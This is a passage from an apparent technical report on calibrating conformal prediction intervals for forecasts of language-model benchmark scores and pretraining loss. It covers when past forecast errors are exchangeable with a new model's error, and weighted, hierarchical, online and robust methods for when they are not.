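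In *PolyPythias*, each checkpoint's agreement with the final checkpoint of its run rose to a κ of about 0.5 by step 1,000, stayed there until about step 10,000, and then climbed until training ended at step 143,000. Final models trained from two different seeds agreed with a κ of about 0.5, so a late checkpoint resembles its own final model more closely than a separate run does.

The variation between seeds also changes during training. In *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds*, Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel (2025) compared the next-word probabilities of five *PolyPythias* seeds. The runs became more alike between about steps 16 and 256, grew apart until about step 2,000, and then slowly converged again. Runs of larger models converged faster, while runs of the smallest models ended about as far apart as they had started. Loss fell throughout, so the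 loss curve alone would not have shown these changes.

The results for 410 million parameters include an unusual run, because one of the five seeds, seed 3, had failed at that size. But the same broad pattern appeared at the other sizes. Errors measured at step 2,000 can therefore have a different distribution from errors at the end of training, even if each error comes from a separate run.

Treating checkpoints from the same run as separate cases can reduce coverage considerably. Suppose the late checkpoints of a run all have almost the same forecast error. A developer who calibrates on 100 of these checkpoints has, in effect, a single error. A new run's error is as likely to be larger as smaller, so the nominal 90% interval has about 50% coverage.

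Using a few runs only partly solves this. Yamaguchi and colleagues evaluated each run at six checkpoints between steps 5,000 and 10,000, so three runs with different seeds would give 18 errors. Eighteen independent errors would be enough for a 90% interval, but if the six errors within each run are nearly equal, coverage for a fourth run is only about 75%.

The same distinction matters for their error bars. They call a gain from the warm-up stable if its average exceeds its standard deviation across those six checkpoints. That standard deviation measures how much the gain fluctuates within a pair of runs, but a different seed could raise or lower all six results together.

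### Families and shared errors

Forecast errors can be strongly correlated and still exchangeable, so correlation alone does not invalidate a conformal interval. Ten runs of one recipe share whatever the forecaster gets wrong about that recipe. An eleventh run shares the same error, and an interval calibrated on the first ten allows for it. The interval may not be valid for a model from a different family, because the shared part of the error may be different.

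Suppose a developer has 20 past models, five from each of four families, and the errors within each family are identical. The 90% interval uses the 19th smallest error, which belongs to the worst family. It always covers a new model from one of the four families, but covers a model from a fifth family with probability 4/5, if the five families are exchangeable. The chance that this calibration set gives new families less than 80% coverage is 0.8⁴, or 41%, compared with 7% for 20 independent models.

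Real errors within a family are similar but not identical. If ρ is the correlation between two models of the same family and each family has m models, a common estimate of the number of independent cases is

effective number = n/(1 + (m − 1)ρ)

For example, suppose family averages vary with a standard deviation of 4 points, and models vary around their family's average with a standard deviation of 2. Then ρ is 16/(16 + 4) = 0.8, and 20 models in families of five provide about as much information as 4.8 independent ones. The formula is exact for the precision of an average but only a rough guide for a conformal interval. It still shows whether the developer effectively has closer to 20 cases or to four.

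Zhang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities*, analysed thousands of models with scores on six benchmarks. Three combinations of the six scores explained about 95% of the variation between models, and only the first rose clearly with training compute. A forecast based only on compute therefore does not capture the other two, so a model's errors on the six benchmarks will tend to be correlated.

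Base models (models before any fine-tuning) trained with more compute often scored lower than base models from other families trained with less. Shared family effects would produce this pattern, although random variation between runs could also contribute.

These results concern answers and scores, so they don't give the correlation between forecast errors. That correlation also depends on the forecaster, because some of the shared variation is general ability, which a good forecaster already predicts. The closest direct evidence is the earlier result from *Neural Neural Scaling Laws*, where errors were about four times as large on unfamiliar families as on new seeds of familiar models. Developers can check for this difference in their own data by leaving out one family at a time and comparing the errors with those from leaving out single models.

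### Which score boundaries moved over time

Later models differ from earlier ones in many ways at once, so the relation a forecaster relies on may have changed. Zhang and colleagues tested for such a change in the relation between a base model's training compute and its scores after post-training, which includes instruction tuning and reinforcement learning.

For each benchmark, they estimated a capability boundary, the score that 98% of post-trained models with a given amount of compute do not exceed. They described it with an S-shaped curve,

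q(z) = y₀ + L/(1 + e^(−(a + bz)))

where z is the base-10 logarithm of training compute, y₀ is the lowest level, L is the height of the rise, and a and b set its position and steepness. They divided leaderboard models into four periods: up to June 2024, then July to September 2024, October to December 2024, and January to March 2025. They fitted the curve to one period and tested it on the next, using only the range of compute that the two periods shared. The test therefore separates the effect of time from extrapolation in compute.

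On BBH, GPQA, MMLU-Pro and MUSR, which test knowledge and reasoning, the share of next-period models that scored under the boundary stayed within 2 percentage points of the intended 98%. The boundary moved on MATH Level 5, a set of hard mathematics problems, and to a lesser extent on IFEval, a test of instruction following. In the earliest comparison, too many newer models scored above the old boundary on these two tests.

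The coverage error, measured separately at different levels of compute and averaged over all six benchmarks, was 1.8 points in the period used for fitting and 2.2 points in the next. Most of the error therefore came from the fit, and moving forward one period added only 0.4 points.

However, 2 points is a large error for a 98% boundary. If coverage is 96%, twice as many models exceed the boundary as intended. The boundary also describes only the best models. The typical score at a given compute could rise while the 98th percentile stays the same, and an interval for an ordinary new model would then be in the wrong place. Stable boundaries are encouraging for compute-based forecasts, but they don't establish that the forecast errors are exchangeable over time.

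The periods in this test were short, so Zhang and colleagues also evaluated about 2,400 models missing from the leaderboard, released between April 2024 and March 2026. The old boundaries still lay above the best new scores on most tasks. The main exceptions were again on MATH Level 5, where the boundary rose mostly among models with the most compute.

Exchangeability also depends on the choice of predictor. In a separate analysis by model size and date, the estimated boundary for 13-billion-parameter models rose from 3% to 94% on MATH Level 5 between the earliest and latest dates, and from 15% to 52% on MMLU-Pro. The MMLU-Pro boundary was fairly stable at a given compute but not at a given size, likely because developers now train small models on much more text, which increases compute without changing size. Past errors from a forecaster based on size would be a poor guide to its errors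 on such models.

Zhang and colleagues suggest watching for too many new models above the old boundary as a sign that a new training method has moved it. A developer with fewer models can check for such a change using the ranks of the forecast errors. If the errors of 20 models are exchangeable, the probability that the three newest models have the three largest errors is 1 in 1,140. The forecaster must not have been fitted to any of the 20.

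This check can't detect much without several new models, so passing it with one or two is very weak evidence of exchangeability. With 19 past models and one new one, the strongest possible result is that the new model has the largest error, which happens 5% of the time by chance.

### The 2026 change in the loss trend

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, gives the company's internal record of its base models' pretraining loss. The record uses log-perplexity, which is the average of −ln p, where p is the probability the model gave to each actual next token (Raschka, 2026, *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*). When log-perplexity falls by 0.1, the geometric mean of these probabilities rises by about 10.5%.

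Researchers at METR, an independent evaluator of AI models, analysed results for 13 models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same held-out code from OpenAI (Cotra and Denain, 2026, *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*). In a fit with one change of slope, log-perplexity fell by about 0.022 a year until February 2026 and about 0.156 a year afterwards, 7.1 times as fast.

If a developer had forecast loss by extending the earlier trend, the forecast would be too high by a further 0.156 − 0.022 = 0.134 for each year after the break, or about 0.011 a month. The new trend would fall below a conformal interval that extends 0.02 on each side after 1.8 months, and below one that extends 0.05 after four and a half months. Loss fell by only about 0.07 over the three years before the break, and even an interval that extended that far on each side would be too narrow after little more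 than six months.

Coverage declines before the trend leaves the interval. Suppose the past errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 0.01 and the interval had exactly 90% coverage before the break. Coverage would then be about 70% after one month, 28% after two and 4% after three. Adding calibration models from before February 2026 would not help, because it would only make the estimate of the old errors more precise.

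One unusual model could delay these misses by widening the interval. *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, a post on the blog Don't Worry About the Vase (2026), points out that GPT-4.5 had a loss similar to that of the later GPT-5.5, which puts GPT-4.5 far ahead of the slow trend. In a small calibration set, its error alone could set the width of every 90% interval. The developer could also calibrate only on models from after the break, but the whole record has only 13 models, and probably fewer than the required nine came after the break.

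The trend tracks loss over release dates, so the break does not show that scaling laws in compute have failed. If OpenAI began using much more compute for pretraining, loss would fall faster over time even if its relation to compute stayed the same. Raschka would like to see the same losses plotted against training compute, which would help to distinguish an increase in compute from a change in that relation.

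*gw's Shortform* (2026), a forum post, proposes that OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining for two years, and that the delayed research and unused compute then took effect together. If so, the fast decline could end once OpenAI has caught up, and intervals calibrated on the fast period would also fail. This is an outsider's interpretation, but a developer would have to consider it before extrapolating the new slope.

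The measurements may also have contributed to the break. Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that the record may not correct for a change of tokenizer, the software that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. That change came long before February 2026, however, so it would affect the earlier slope more than the later one. The held-out dataset is also small.

### Loss and scores changed at different times

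Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, writes that loss can forecast a model's strength after pretraining but does not depend on the later reinforcement learning stage. A forecaster that predicts scores from loss therefore misses the rise in scores when a developer improves that stage.

*The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit* (Lorica, 2026) reports that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a capability index, and that much of the gain came from reinforcement learning. Any rule that predicts this score from loss alone must give both models about the same forecast, so it must miss at least one of them by about 11 points or more.

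Forecast errors from before reasoning models are therefore a poor basis for intervals after them. Conversely, loss can change while the trend in scores does not. The Swedish news site Techkoll reports that the 2026 break in OpenAI's loss does not appear in two broad capability indices (*METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten*, 2026). METR hypothesizes that this is because models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

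The trend in scores broke earlier. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, found that the best score on its capabilities index grew almost twice as fast after April 2024 as before. The timing also seems to differ between developers. *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a forum comment thread, attributes the 2024 break to OpenAI's models and finds a similar one for Anthropic only in late 2025. The data for single developers are sparse, but if this is right, models released in the same month by different companies can follow different trends, so calibrating only on recent models would not make them exchangeable.

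A developer can look for such a break by testing whether a curve that allows for it forecasts better. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) fits several curves to part of the data on each of four capability measures and compares their predictions for the rest. It found strong evidence of acceleration in three of the four. If a curve with faster recent growth predicts held-out models better than a straight line does, the straight line's errors have changed over time, and its old errors should not be used to set the width of new intervals.

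### Changed test settings

Comparable models may still be tested differently. A developer may run past models with one prompt and sampling method and the target model with another, and the forecast errors are then no longer exchangeable.

In *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift*, Doula and Mühlhäuser (2026) measured a related effect for sets of answer options, not for intervals around benchmark scores. They tested eight small language models on four datasets, using three levels of numerical precision at each of four temperatures. Temperature controls how strongly a model favours its most probable answers.

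Prediction sets for MMLU-Pro questions contained the right answer 90.2% of the time, against a 90% target, when calibration and testing used the same setting, a low temperature of 0.5 with 4-bit precision. Coverage averaged 63.9% when calibration used one of the other 11 settings, and fell to 50.8% with the worst of them. The questions and the trained models were the same throughout.

Temperature can cause this. Suppose the nonconformity score is one minus the probability of an answer, and a model gives a wrong answer a probability of 70% and the right one 30%. The right answer then has a score of 0.70, so a prediction set with a calibrated limit of 0.75 includes it. Lowering the temperature from 1 to 0.5 squares the probabilities and rescales them to add up to 1, which leaves the right answer with about 16%. Its score rises to about 0.84, and the same limit now excludes it.

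The loss of coverage varied greatly between datasets. On CommonsenseQA, coverage fell from 91.2% to an average of 82.7%, while on a set of commands for mobile phones it stayed within a few points of the target. Some mismatches raised coverage. Doula and Mühlhäuser found no consistent order of settings that a developer could use to predict how much coverage would fall.

These losses do not apply directly to score forecasts, where each model gives one error instead of one per question. But a change in settings can shift all the new scores in the same direction. The BenchPress study noted that different testing software alone can move a score by more than 5 points. If the errors are normally distributed, a 5-point shift reduces the coverage of a 90% interval of ±8 points to about 73%.

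A change in settings is easier to measure than most changes because the past models still exist. The developer can run several of them again in the new settings and compare each score with the old one. If all the scores move by a similar amount, the settings have changed the scores. If the differences are small and go both ways, the old forecast errors are probably still usable. The same check applies to the settings of a language model used as the forecaster.

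### Contamination and saturation

Contamination occurs when benchmark questions appear in a model's training data. Models trained after a benchmark's publication are more likely to be contaminated than earlier ones, so a difference in release date can make the target model non-exchangeable with the calibration models even if their training methods are the same.

Zhang and colleagues looked for this on the 2025 questions of AIME, a mathematics competition. They predicted each model's AIME score from its score on MATH-500, another mathematics benchmark, with both on the logit scale:

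logit(AIME score) = α + β · logit(MATH-500 score) + γ

The constant γ applies only to models released after the AIME questions were published. A positive γ would mean that these models score higher on AIME than expected from their MATH-500 results. For this forecaster, γ is the average shift in its errors after the questions were published.

With 90 models, the estimate of γ was positive, but chance could easily explain it (p = 0.15). Zhang and colleagues therefore found no clear sign of contamination, but acknowledge that a modest effect remains possible. The test would also miss contamination that raised both scores by matching amounts. All 90 models came out after MATH-500, so the training data for any of them could have included its questions.

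Forecast errors tend to shrink as a benchmark saturates (scores approach 100%), so intervals calibrated on earlier, weaker models will often be too wide. Coverage may be above 90%, but the intervals no longer distinguish between the models.

When a benchmark saturates, evaluators usually replace it with a harder one, for which the developer has few past scores. This is a current difficulty for METR, whose *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) describes capabilities relevant to AI research as increasingly hard to measure. Plotting past errors against the forecast score can reveal saturation early.

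### Comparisons and diagnostics

| Comparison | Reason for or against exchangeability | Evidence | Usable diagnostic |
|---|---|---|---|
| New seed, same recipe | For: only a random draw differs | van der Wal and colleagues found two outliers in 50 runs | Check for loss spikes, and apply the same restart rule to every run |
| Checkpoints of one run | Against: each develops from the last, and scores change with time | Late checkpoints resemble their own final model more than another seed does | Compare the variation within runs with the variation between them |
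| Model from a new family | Doubtful: errors shared within past families may not carry over | Errors in *Neural Neural Scaling Laws* were about four times as large as for new seeds | Leave out one whole family at a time |
| Later version, forecast from compute | Mixed: new methods can raise scores at the same compute | Zhang and colleagues found stable boundaries on four of six benchmarks | Check coverage in the next period and the ranks of the newest errors |
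| Later version, forecast from date | Against: the rate of progress can change | Cotra and Denain found loss falling 7.1 times as fast after February 2026 | Test curves with and without a change of slope on held-out models |
| Later version, forecast from loss | Against: post-training can raise scores without changing loss | GPT-4o and o3 had similar loss but capability scores of 127 and 149 | Compare errors before and after a change in post-training |
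| Same benchmark, new test settings | Against: the scores come from different procedures | Doula and Mühlhäuser measured a fall from 90% to 64% coverage, for answer sets | Run several past models again in the new settings |
| Benchmark with possible contamination | Doubtful: later models may have seen the questions | No clear shift on AIME 2025 among 90 models | Compare errors before and after the questions appeared |
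| Benchmark near saturation | Against: errors shrink near the top of the scale | The boundary for 13-billion-parameter models reached 94% on MATH Level 5 | Plot past errors against the forecast score |

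## Intervals for data that are not exchangeable

When past models and the target model are not exchangeable, the developer can still compute a conformal interval, but its guarantee requires a different assumption. Depending on the method, the developer may assume that recent releases resemble the target more than old ones do, that only the mix of models has changed, that whole families are exchangeable even though single models are not, or that the errors can shift only by a limited amount. Online methods need none of these assumptions, but they control the share of misses over many forecasts, not the chance of a miss on the next one.

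### Less weight on older releases

If forecast errors drift slowly, the errors on recent releases are the best guide to the next one. Barber, Candès and colleagues (2022), in *Conformal Prediction Beyond Exchangeability*, therefore give each past case a weight wᵢ between 0 and 1, which the developer fixes without looking at the errors. The target has a weight of 1. Dividing by the total gives the normalized weights

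w̃ᵢ = wᵢ/(w₁ + … + wₙ + 1)

The developer sorts the past errors from smallest to largest and adds up their normalized weights until the sum reaches 1 − α. The error at that point is q, and the interval is f(X) ± q. The target also has a weight, but its error is still unknown, so the method treats that error as infinite. If the target's weight is more than α, the weights of the past errors never add up to 1 − α, and the interval is the whole range. With equal weights, this is ordinary split conformal prediction.

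For any joint distribution of the cases,

coverage ≥ 1 − α − Σ w̃ᵢ · d(R, Rⁱ)

where R is the list of all n+1 errors, Rⁱ is the list after past case i and the target trade places, and d is the total variation distance. This distance is the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap at all. The sum is therefore an upper bound on the coverage gap. Under exchangeability, trading places changes nothing and the sum is zero, so unnecessary weights cost no coverage, although they usually make the interval less stable.

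If the cases are independent, d(R, Rⁱ) is at most 2dᵢ, where dᵢ is the distance between the distributions of case i and the target. The factor of 2 appears because swapping case i with the target changes the distribution at two positions in the list.

Suppose a developer has errors from 40 past releases. The error from the newest release has a weight of 0.95, the one before it 0.95² = 0.90, and so on down to 0.95⁴⁰ = 0.13. The target has a weight of 1, so the weights add up to 17.6. Suppose also that the cases are independent and that their distribution drifts by 0.01 in total variation distance per release, so the distribution of a case j releases back is at most 0.01j from the target's.

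| Weights | Target's own share | 90% interval | Largest possible loss of coverage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal | 2.4% | bounded | 40 points |
| Shrinking by a factor of 0.95 | 5.7% | bounded | 27 points |
| Shrinking by a factor of 0.90 | 10.1% | whole range | none |

With a factor of 0.90, no amount of history gives a bounded 90% interval, because the past weights 0.9 + 0.81 + 0.73 + … always sum to less than 9 and the target's share stays above 10%. A factor of 0.95 gives a bounded 90% interval from 13 past releases onwards, but never a bounded 95% interval. It also lets a single unusually large recent error widen the interval. When the target's share is 5.7%, past errors larger than q can have at most 10 − 5.7 = 4.3% of the weight. Each of the five newest releases has more than that, so q is at least as large as the largest of their errors.

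The guaranteed coverage in this example is only 63% with the 0.95 weights and 50% with equal weights. For independent cases, a slightly sharper bound replaces 2dᵢ with 2dᵢ − dᵢ², but the possible coverage losses are still 24 and 35 points. Keeping the loss under 5 points with the 0.95 weights would require a drift below about 0.002 per release.

The actual loss of coverage can be much smaller than the bound. Suppose the signed errors are normally distributed, with a mean that starts at zero and shifts by a fortieth of a standard deviation with each release, which is a drift of about 0.01 per release. After 40 releases, the unweighted interval still has a coverage of roughly 81%, a loss of 9 points compared with the 40 allowed by the bound.

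Barber and colleagues ran their experiments with a factor of 0.99, a least-squares forecaster and a coverage target of 90%. They used two artificial data sets and a third with 3,444 records of electricity transfers between two Australian states. They also tested a version that gives recent cases more weight when fitting the forecaster.

| Data | No weights | Weighted errors | Weighted errors and fit |
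|---|---|---|---|
| Gradual drift | 83.8% | 88.8% | 90.7% |
| Two sudden changes | 83.5% | 88.4% | 90.6% |
| Electricity | 85.2% | 89.0% | 89.3% |

Weighting only the errors made the intervals wider, but weighting the fit as well made the forecaster more accurate and the intervals narrower than the unweighted ones, by 31% on the data with sudden changes and by 7 to 8% on the other two datasets. These series were long, whereas with only 40 releases, a factor of 0.99 leaves the oldest release with a weight of 0.67, which is close to equal weighting.

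Ordinary full conformal prediction does not allow a weighted fit. To allow one, Barber and colleagues pick one of the n+1 cases at random, with probabilities equal to the normalized weights, and swap its position in time with the target's before fitting the forecaster. The coverage bound then holds even when the fit depends on the order of the cases. Split conformal prediction does not need this step.

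Weights that shrink with age handle a sudden change poorly. If the errors changed completely ten releases ago, the 30 older releases still have 51% of the weight, and the bound allows coverage to fall 51 percentage points below its target. A developer who knows the date of the change from another source, such as the announcement of a new training method, can give the older releases a weight of zero. The ten newer releases are then enough for a 90% interval with no loss of coverage, provided nothing else has changed. Searching the errors for the date would make the weights depend on the data, and the simple bound would no longer apply.

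### A known change in the mix of models

Sometimes the new models differ from the old ones only in how common each kind is. Statisticians call this covariate shift: the distribution of the descriptions X changes, but the distribution of scores Y for a given description stays the same. Tibshirani, Barber and colleagues (2019), in *Conformal Prediction Under Covariate Shift*, showed how to restore the full guarantee. The weight of a case is the likelihood ratio

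w(x) = (probability density of x under the new conditions)/(density of x under the old conditions)

and the normalized weight of past case i is w(Xᵢ)/(w(X₁) + … + w(Xₙ) + w(X)), where X describes the target. The developer then finds q as before, again treating the target's own error as infinite.

Suppose 24 of 30 calibration models are ordinary language models and six are reasoning models, which write out intermediate steps before they answer. Reasoning models made up 20% of the old population but make up 50% of the new one. Each reasoning model therefore has a weight of 0.5/0.2 = 2.5, and each ordinary model has a weight of 0.5/0.8 = 0.625. The 30 weights add up to 30, so if the target is a reasoning model, its share of the total weight is 2.5/32.5, or 7.7%. That leaves 2.3% of the allowed 10% for past errors larger than q. One ordinary model, with a share of 1.9%, can have an error larger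 than q, but no reasoning model can. The interval must therefore extend at least as far as the largest error among the six reasoning models.

Those six models alone are too few for a 90% interval, which requires at least nine. The weighted interval is bounded because its 90% coverage is an average over the new mix of models, so coverage for reasoning models alone may be lower. The ordinary models help less as the share of reasoning models in the new population grows. Once that share exceeds two-thirds, the interval for a reasoning model is the whole range.

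Unequal weights also make the result vary more by chance. A common estimate of the effective number of cases is (Σwᵢ)²/Σwᵢ², which is 19 for the 30 models in this example.

Tibshirani and colleagues tested weighted conformal prediction on 1,503 noise measurements of aircraft wing sections, which they resampled to make some conditions more common. Over 5,000 random divisions of the data, unweighted split conformal intervals covered an average of 82.2% of the resampled cases, against a target of 90%. Weighting by the true likelihood ratio raised average coverage to 90.8%. The weighted intervals' coverage varied more between divisions than coverage did without a shift, entirely because the effective sample was smaller.

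In practice, the developer has to estimate the ratio. Tibshirani and colleagues trained a classifier to tell old cases from new ones and used p/(1 − p) as the weight, where p is the estimated probability that a case is new. Average coverage was 91.0% with both logistic regression and random forests. But they had nearly 200 new cases to learn from. A developer with one upcoming model has only one description, so they must assume the new mix instead of estimating it.

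An error in these weights can reduce coverage even when the data are exchangeable, which fixed weights do not do. The method also fails if the relation between a model's description and its score has changed, as when a new training method raises scores at the same compute.

*Conformal Validity Guarantees Exist for Any Data Distribution* (2024) points out that standard covariate shift also requires a target distribution fixed in advance, so the new mix must not depend on the past results. A developer who chooses the next model's size or recipe after seeing which past models did best breaks this condition. A variant called feedback covariate shift allows such a choice, but the weights must account for how the past data influenced the choice.

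In theory, weighting can handle any form of non-exchangeability. Angelopoulos and colleagues give a version that weights every possible ordering of the cases by its probability and keeps the full guarantee. This version requires knowing the probability of each ordering, and 41 cases have about 3 × 10⁴⁹ orderings.

### No overlap in compute

The likelihood ratio exists only if the old conditions could have produced every model that the new ones can. Suppose all past models used at most 10²⁴ arithmetic operations in training, while the target uses 10²⁵. The old density at the target's compute is zero, so the ratio there would require dividing by zero. The past models have no chance of occurring under the new conditions, so their errors get zero weight. All the weight falls on the target's own unknown error, so the interval must cover the whole range from 0 to 100%.

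Software can hide this problem. In the wing-section experiment, the random forest sometimes estimated the probability p that a case was new as 1, which gave an infinite weight, so Tibshirani and colleagues limited p to between 0.01 and 0.99. If a developer with 40 past models does the same, and a classifier separates the two compute ranges perfectly, the target gets a weight of 0.99/0.01 = 99 and each past model gets 1/99. The target's share of the total weight is then 99.6%, and the interval is still the whole range. With 88,209 past models the interval would become bounded, but only because of the arbitrary limits on p, since none of those models would be any closer to the target.

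Failures are harder to notice with fixed weights, which give a bounded interval for a target of any size because the formula doesn't use compute. Their coverage bound depends only on the errors, so a much larger target doesn't weaken it if the forecaster errs in the same way at that scale. But no past error comes from that scale, so the developer has to assume that the total variation distance is small. The moving-cut calibration described earlier makes this assumption more plausible, because its errors at least come from extrapolations.

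### A model from a new family

To forecast a model from a new family, a developer can treat families as the exchangeable unit, as with the score tables. *Distribution-Free Prediction Sets for Two-Layer Hierarchical Models* (Dunn, Wasserman and Ramdas, 2018) describes several ways to do this. The simplest is again to draw one model at random from each family, so a 90% interval needs nine families.

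One random draw leaves out most of the data, and another draw would give a different interval, so Dunn and colleagues also repeat the draw many times. For each draw, they find the miss rate at which the interval would only just exclude a given candidate score. They average these rates and keep the candidate if the average is at least α. The guaranteed coverage falls to 1 − 2α, or 80% for a nominal 90% interval, though actual coverage is close to 90%, as with the jackknife+.

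Another of their methods averages the error distributions of all the families and takes the interval from that average. It works with any number of families, but its coverage is guaranteed only as that number approaches infinity. They recommend it to people who can accept this limitation, and repeated draws to people who need a guarantee with finitely many families.

Hierarchical conformal prediction uses all the models at once and keeps the full 1 − α guarantee. Mallick, Tchetgen Tchetgen and colleagues (2026) explain in *Generalized Hierarchical Conformal Prediction* that each of K calibration families gets a weight of 1/(K+1), split equally among its members. The remaining 1/(K+1) goes to the new family and is treated as an infinite error. The families must be exchangeable, and so must the members within each family.

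With four families, the infinite error has a weight of 20%, however many members each family has. This gives the same 80% limit as in the earlier four-family example.

With few families, hierarchical conformal prediction can also give wider intervals than drawing one model at random from each family. With ten families of three models each, the new family's share is 1/11, or 9.1%, which leaves 0.9% of the allowed 10% for past errors larger than q. Each model's share is 3.0%, so q has to be the largest of all 30 errors. With one random model per family, q is the largest of only ten errors, and average coverage is still 10/11, or 91%. With 19 families of three, the hierarchical method leaves 5% for larger errors, so q is the fourth largest of the 57.

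### Another member of a known family

A developer more often wants to forecast the next model in a family that already has some tested members. One valid approach, according to Dunn and colleagues, uses only the errors from that family, but few families have the nine comparable models that a 90% interval needs. Ordinary hierarchical conformal prediction uses the other families but has to ignore the tested members of the target's own family.

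Mallick and colleagues combine the two. Suppose the target's family has four tested members, and there are 20 other families with six members each, besides some smaller families:

1. Keep the 20 families that have more than four members, and fit the forecaster to the smaller families.
2. Pick one of the 20 at random, pretend that the target's family will have the same size as this one, and remove it from the calibration.
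3. In each of the remaining 19 families and in the target's family, use the first two members to adjust the forecaster to that family.
4. Compute the errors on the other members. Each of the 20 families gets a weight of 5%, shared equally among these members.

The target's family now has an assumed size of six. Two members went into the adjustment, two supply errors, and two are unknown. Only the two unknown members count as infinite errors, and their combined weight is 2.5%, compared with 1/21 = 4.8% if the developer had ignored the four tested members. Adjusting the forecasts to the family can matter more than this reduction in weight, because it removes part of the error that the members share. For example, if a family always scores 5 points above its forecasts, its errors will be smaller after the developer uses the first two members to adjust the later forecasts.

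Coverage is at least 1 − α if the families are exchangeable, their sizes are unrelated to how their members behave, and the members of each family are independent draws from that family's own distribution. All three assumptions are doubtful for AI models. Developers tend to extend the families that turn out well, which ties a family's size to its performance. The next member is rarely a random draw, since it is usually the newest and often the largest. The method is better suited to a family of similar fine-tuned models than to one where each member is ten times the size of the last.

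### Adjusting the interval after each result

Adaptive conformal inference, which Gibbs and Candès (2021), in *Adaptive Conformal Inference Under Distribution Shift*, introduced, drops exchangeability and puts nothing in its place. It changes the nominal miss rate after every result:

αₜ₊₁ = αₜ + γ(α − errₜ)

Here α is the intended miss rate, αₜ is the rate used for forecast t, errₜ is 1 after a miss and 0 after a hit, and γ is a step size. If α, αₜ and γ are all 0.1, a hit raises the rate used for the next forecast from 10% to 11%, so the next interval can be slightly narrower. A miss lowers that rate to 1%, so the next interval is much wider.

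For any sequence of results, even one chosen by an opponent, the share of misses over T forecasts satisfies

|share of misses − α| ≤ (max{α₁, 1 − α₁} + γ)/(γT)

The proof is short. If αₜ falls below 0, the interval is the whole range and cannot miss, so αₜ rises again. If αₜ exceeds 1, the interval is empty and must miss, so αₜ falls. So αₜ always stays between −γ and 1 + γ. Since every miss lowers αₜ and every hit raises it, this bound keeps the number of misses close to the intended number.

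The guarantee is for the long-run share of misses, so it permits useless forecasts. A forecaster that gives the whole range nine times and then an empty interval misses exactly 10% of the time. Gibbs and Candès later reported a similar criticism, that the method may reach its target only by correcting past mistakes while αₜ swings between values that are too low and too high.

The number of forecasts is the main obstacle for major model releases. Suppose, for illustration, that a developer forecasts six releases a year, starts at α₁ = 0.1, and uses the rank rule with 40 calibration errors.

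| Step size γ | Releases until the miss rate must be within 5 points of 10% | Time at six a year | Whole-range intervals after a first miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.005 | 3,620 | about 600 years | 0 |
| 0.1 | 200 | 33 years | 2 |
| 0.5 | 56 | 9 years | 8 |

Gibbs and Candès used a step of 0.005 to forecast the daily volatility of stock prices, where there are about 250 results a year. Their intervals kept roughly the right coverage on all 12 stocks, including Fannie Mae during the 2008 financial crisis, when ordinary intervals failed. With six results a year, the same step is much too slow. After a break in the trend, it would take 17 misses in a row, or nearly three years, to lower αₜ enough that the interval covers the whole range. A step of 0.5 widens the interval at once, but a single miss then makes the next eight forecasts, more than a year's worth, uninformative.

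Counting benchmarks instead of releases doesn't solve this. If the developer forecasts 40 of a model's scores before its release, all 40 intervals use the same αₜ, and the results arrive together. The developer can update αₜ with the share of the 40 intervals that missed, but T in the bound is still the number of releases.

Later methods choose the step size automatically. In *Conformal Inference for Online Prediction with Arbitrary Distribution Shifts* (2022), Gibbs and Candès run several step sizes in parallel and favour those that have recently done well. This controls coverage over shorter periods, and it worked on stock volatility and counts of COVID-19 cases. *Online conformal inference with retrospective adjustment for faster adaptation to distribution shift* (2025) presents another method meant to respond faster. Both methods can adjust only to model releases that have already happened.

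Another variant, quantile tracking, adjusts the width directly. After a miss, q grows by η(1 − α), and after a hit it shrinks by ηα. With η = 5 points and a 90% target, q grows by 4.5 points or shrinks by 0.5. The interval can therefore grow beyond the largest past error without jumping to the whole range. But benchmark errors can be as large as 100 points, so the bound from Angelopoulos and colleagues allows the miss rate over T forecasts to be off by up to (100 + 5)/(5T), or 21/T. It takes 420 forecasts to bring this bound down to 5 percentage points.

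They also show that with a constant step size, the chance that the next interval contains the true value repeatedly comes close to both 0 and 1, even if the cases are independent draws from one distribution. Steps that shrink over time avoid this if the forecaster stabilizes, but they make the method slower to react to later changes.

Online adjustment is more practical within a single training run, where a developer can forecast each checkpoint's score from the earlier ones. With 154 checkpoints, as in the *PolyPythias* runs, and γ = 0.1, the final miss rate is guaranteed to be within 6.5 percentage points of the target.

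A developer can also use results that arrive one at a time to check whether exchangeability has failed. In a test that Angelopoulos and colleagues describe, each new release gets a p-value, which is the share of all errors so far, including its own, that are at least as large as its own. The developer starts with the number 1 and multiplies it by 2(1 − p) after each release. If the cases are exchangeable and there are no ties, the product has at most a 5% chance of reaching 20, however long the developer keeps checking. The test is slow. With 20 past errors, the product needs at least five new releases to reach 20, even if each has the largest error so far, and by then all five intervals may have missed.

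### Assuming a limit on the shift

Robust methods widen the interval in advance to allow for any shift up to a stated size. The simplest version assumes that the total variation distance between the old and new error distributions is at most r. The probability of any event can then fall by at most r, so an interval with a nominal coverage of 1 − α + r still has a coverage of at least 1 − α after the shift. *When Environments Shift* (2026) gives the same adjustment as a special case of a general formula. The table applies the adjustment to a 90% interval.

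| Assumed limit r | Nominal coverage to use | Fewest calibration cases | Error used as q, out of 99 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 90% | 9 | 90th smallest |
| 0.02 | 92% | 12 | 92nd smallest |
| 0.05 | 95% | 19 | 95th smallest |
| 0.08 | 98% | 49 | 98th smallest |
| 0.09 | 99% | 99 | largest |
| 0.10 or more | 100% | impossible | none |

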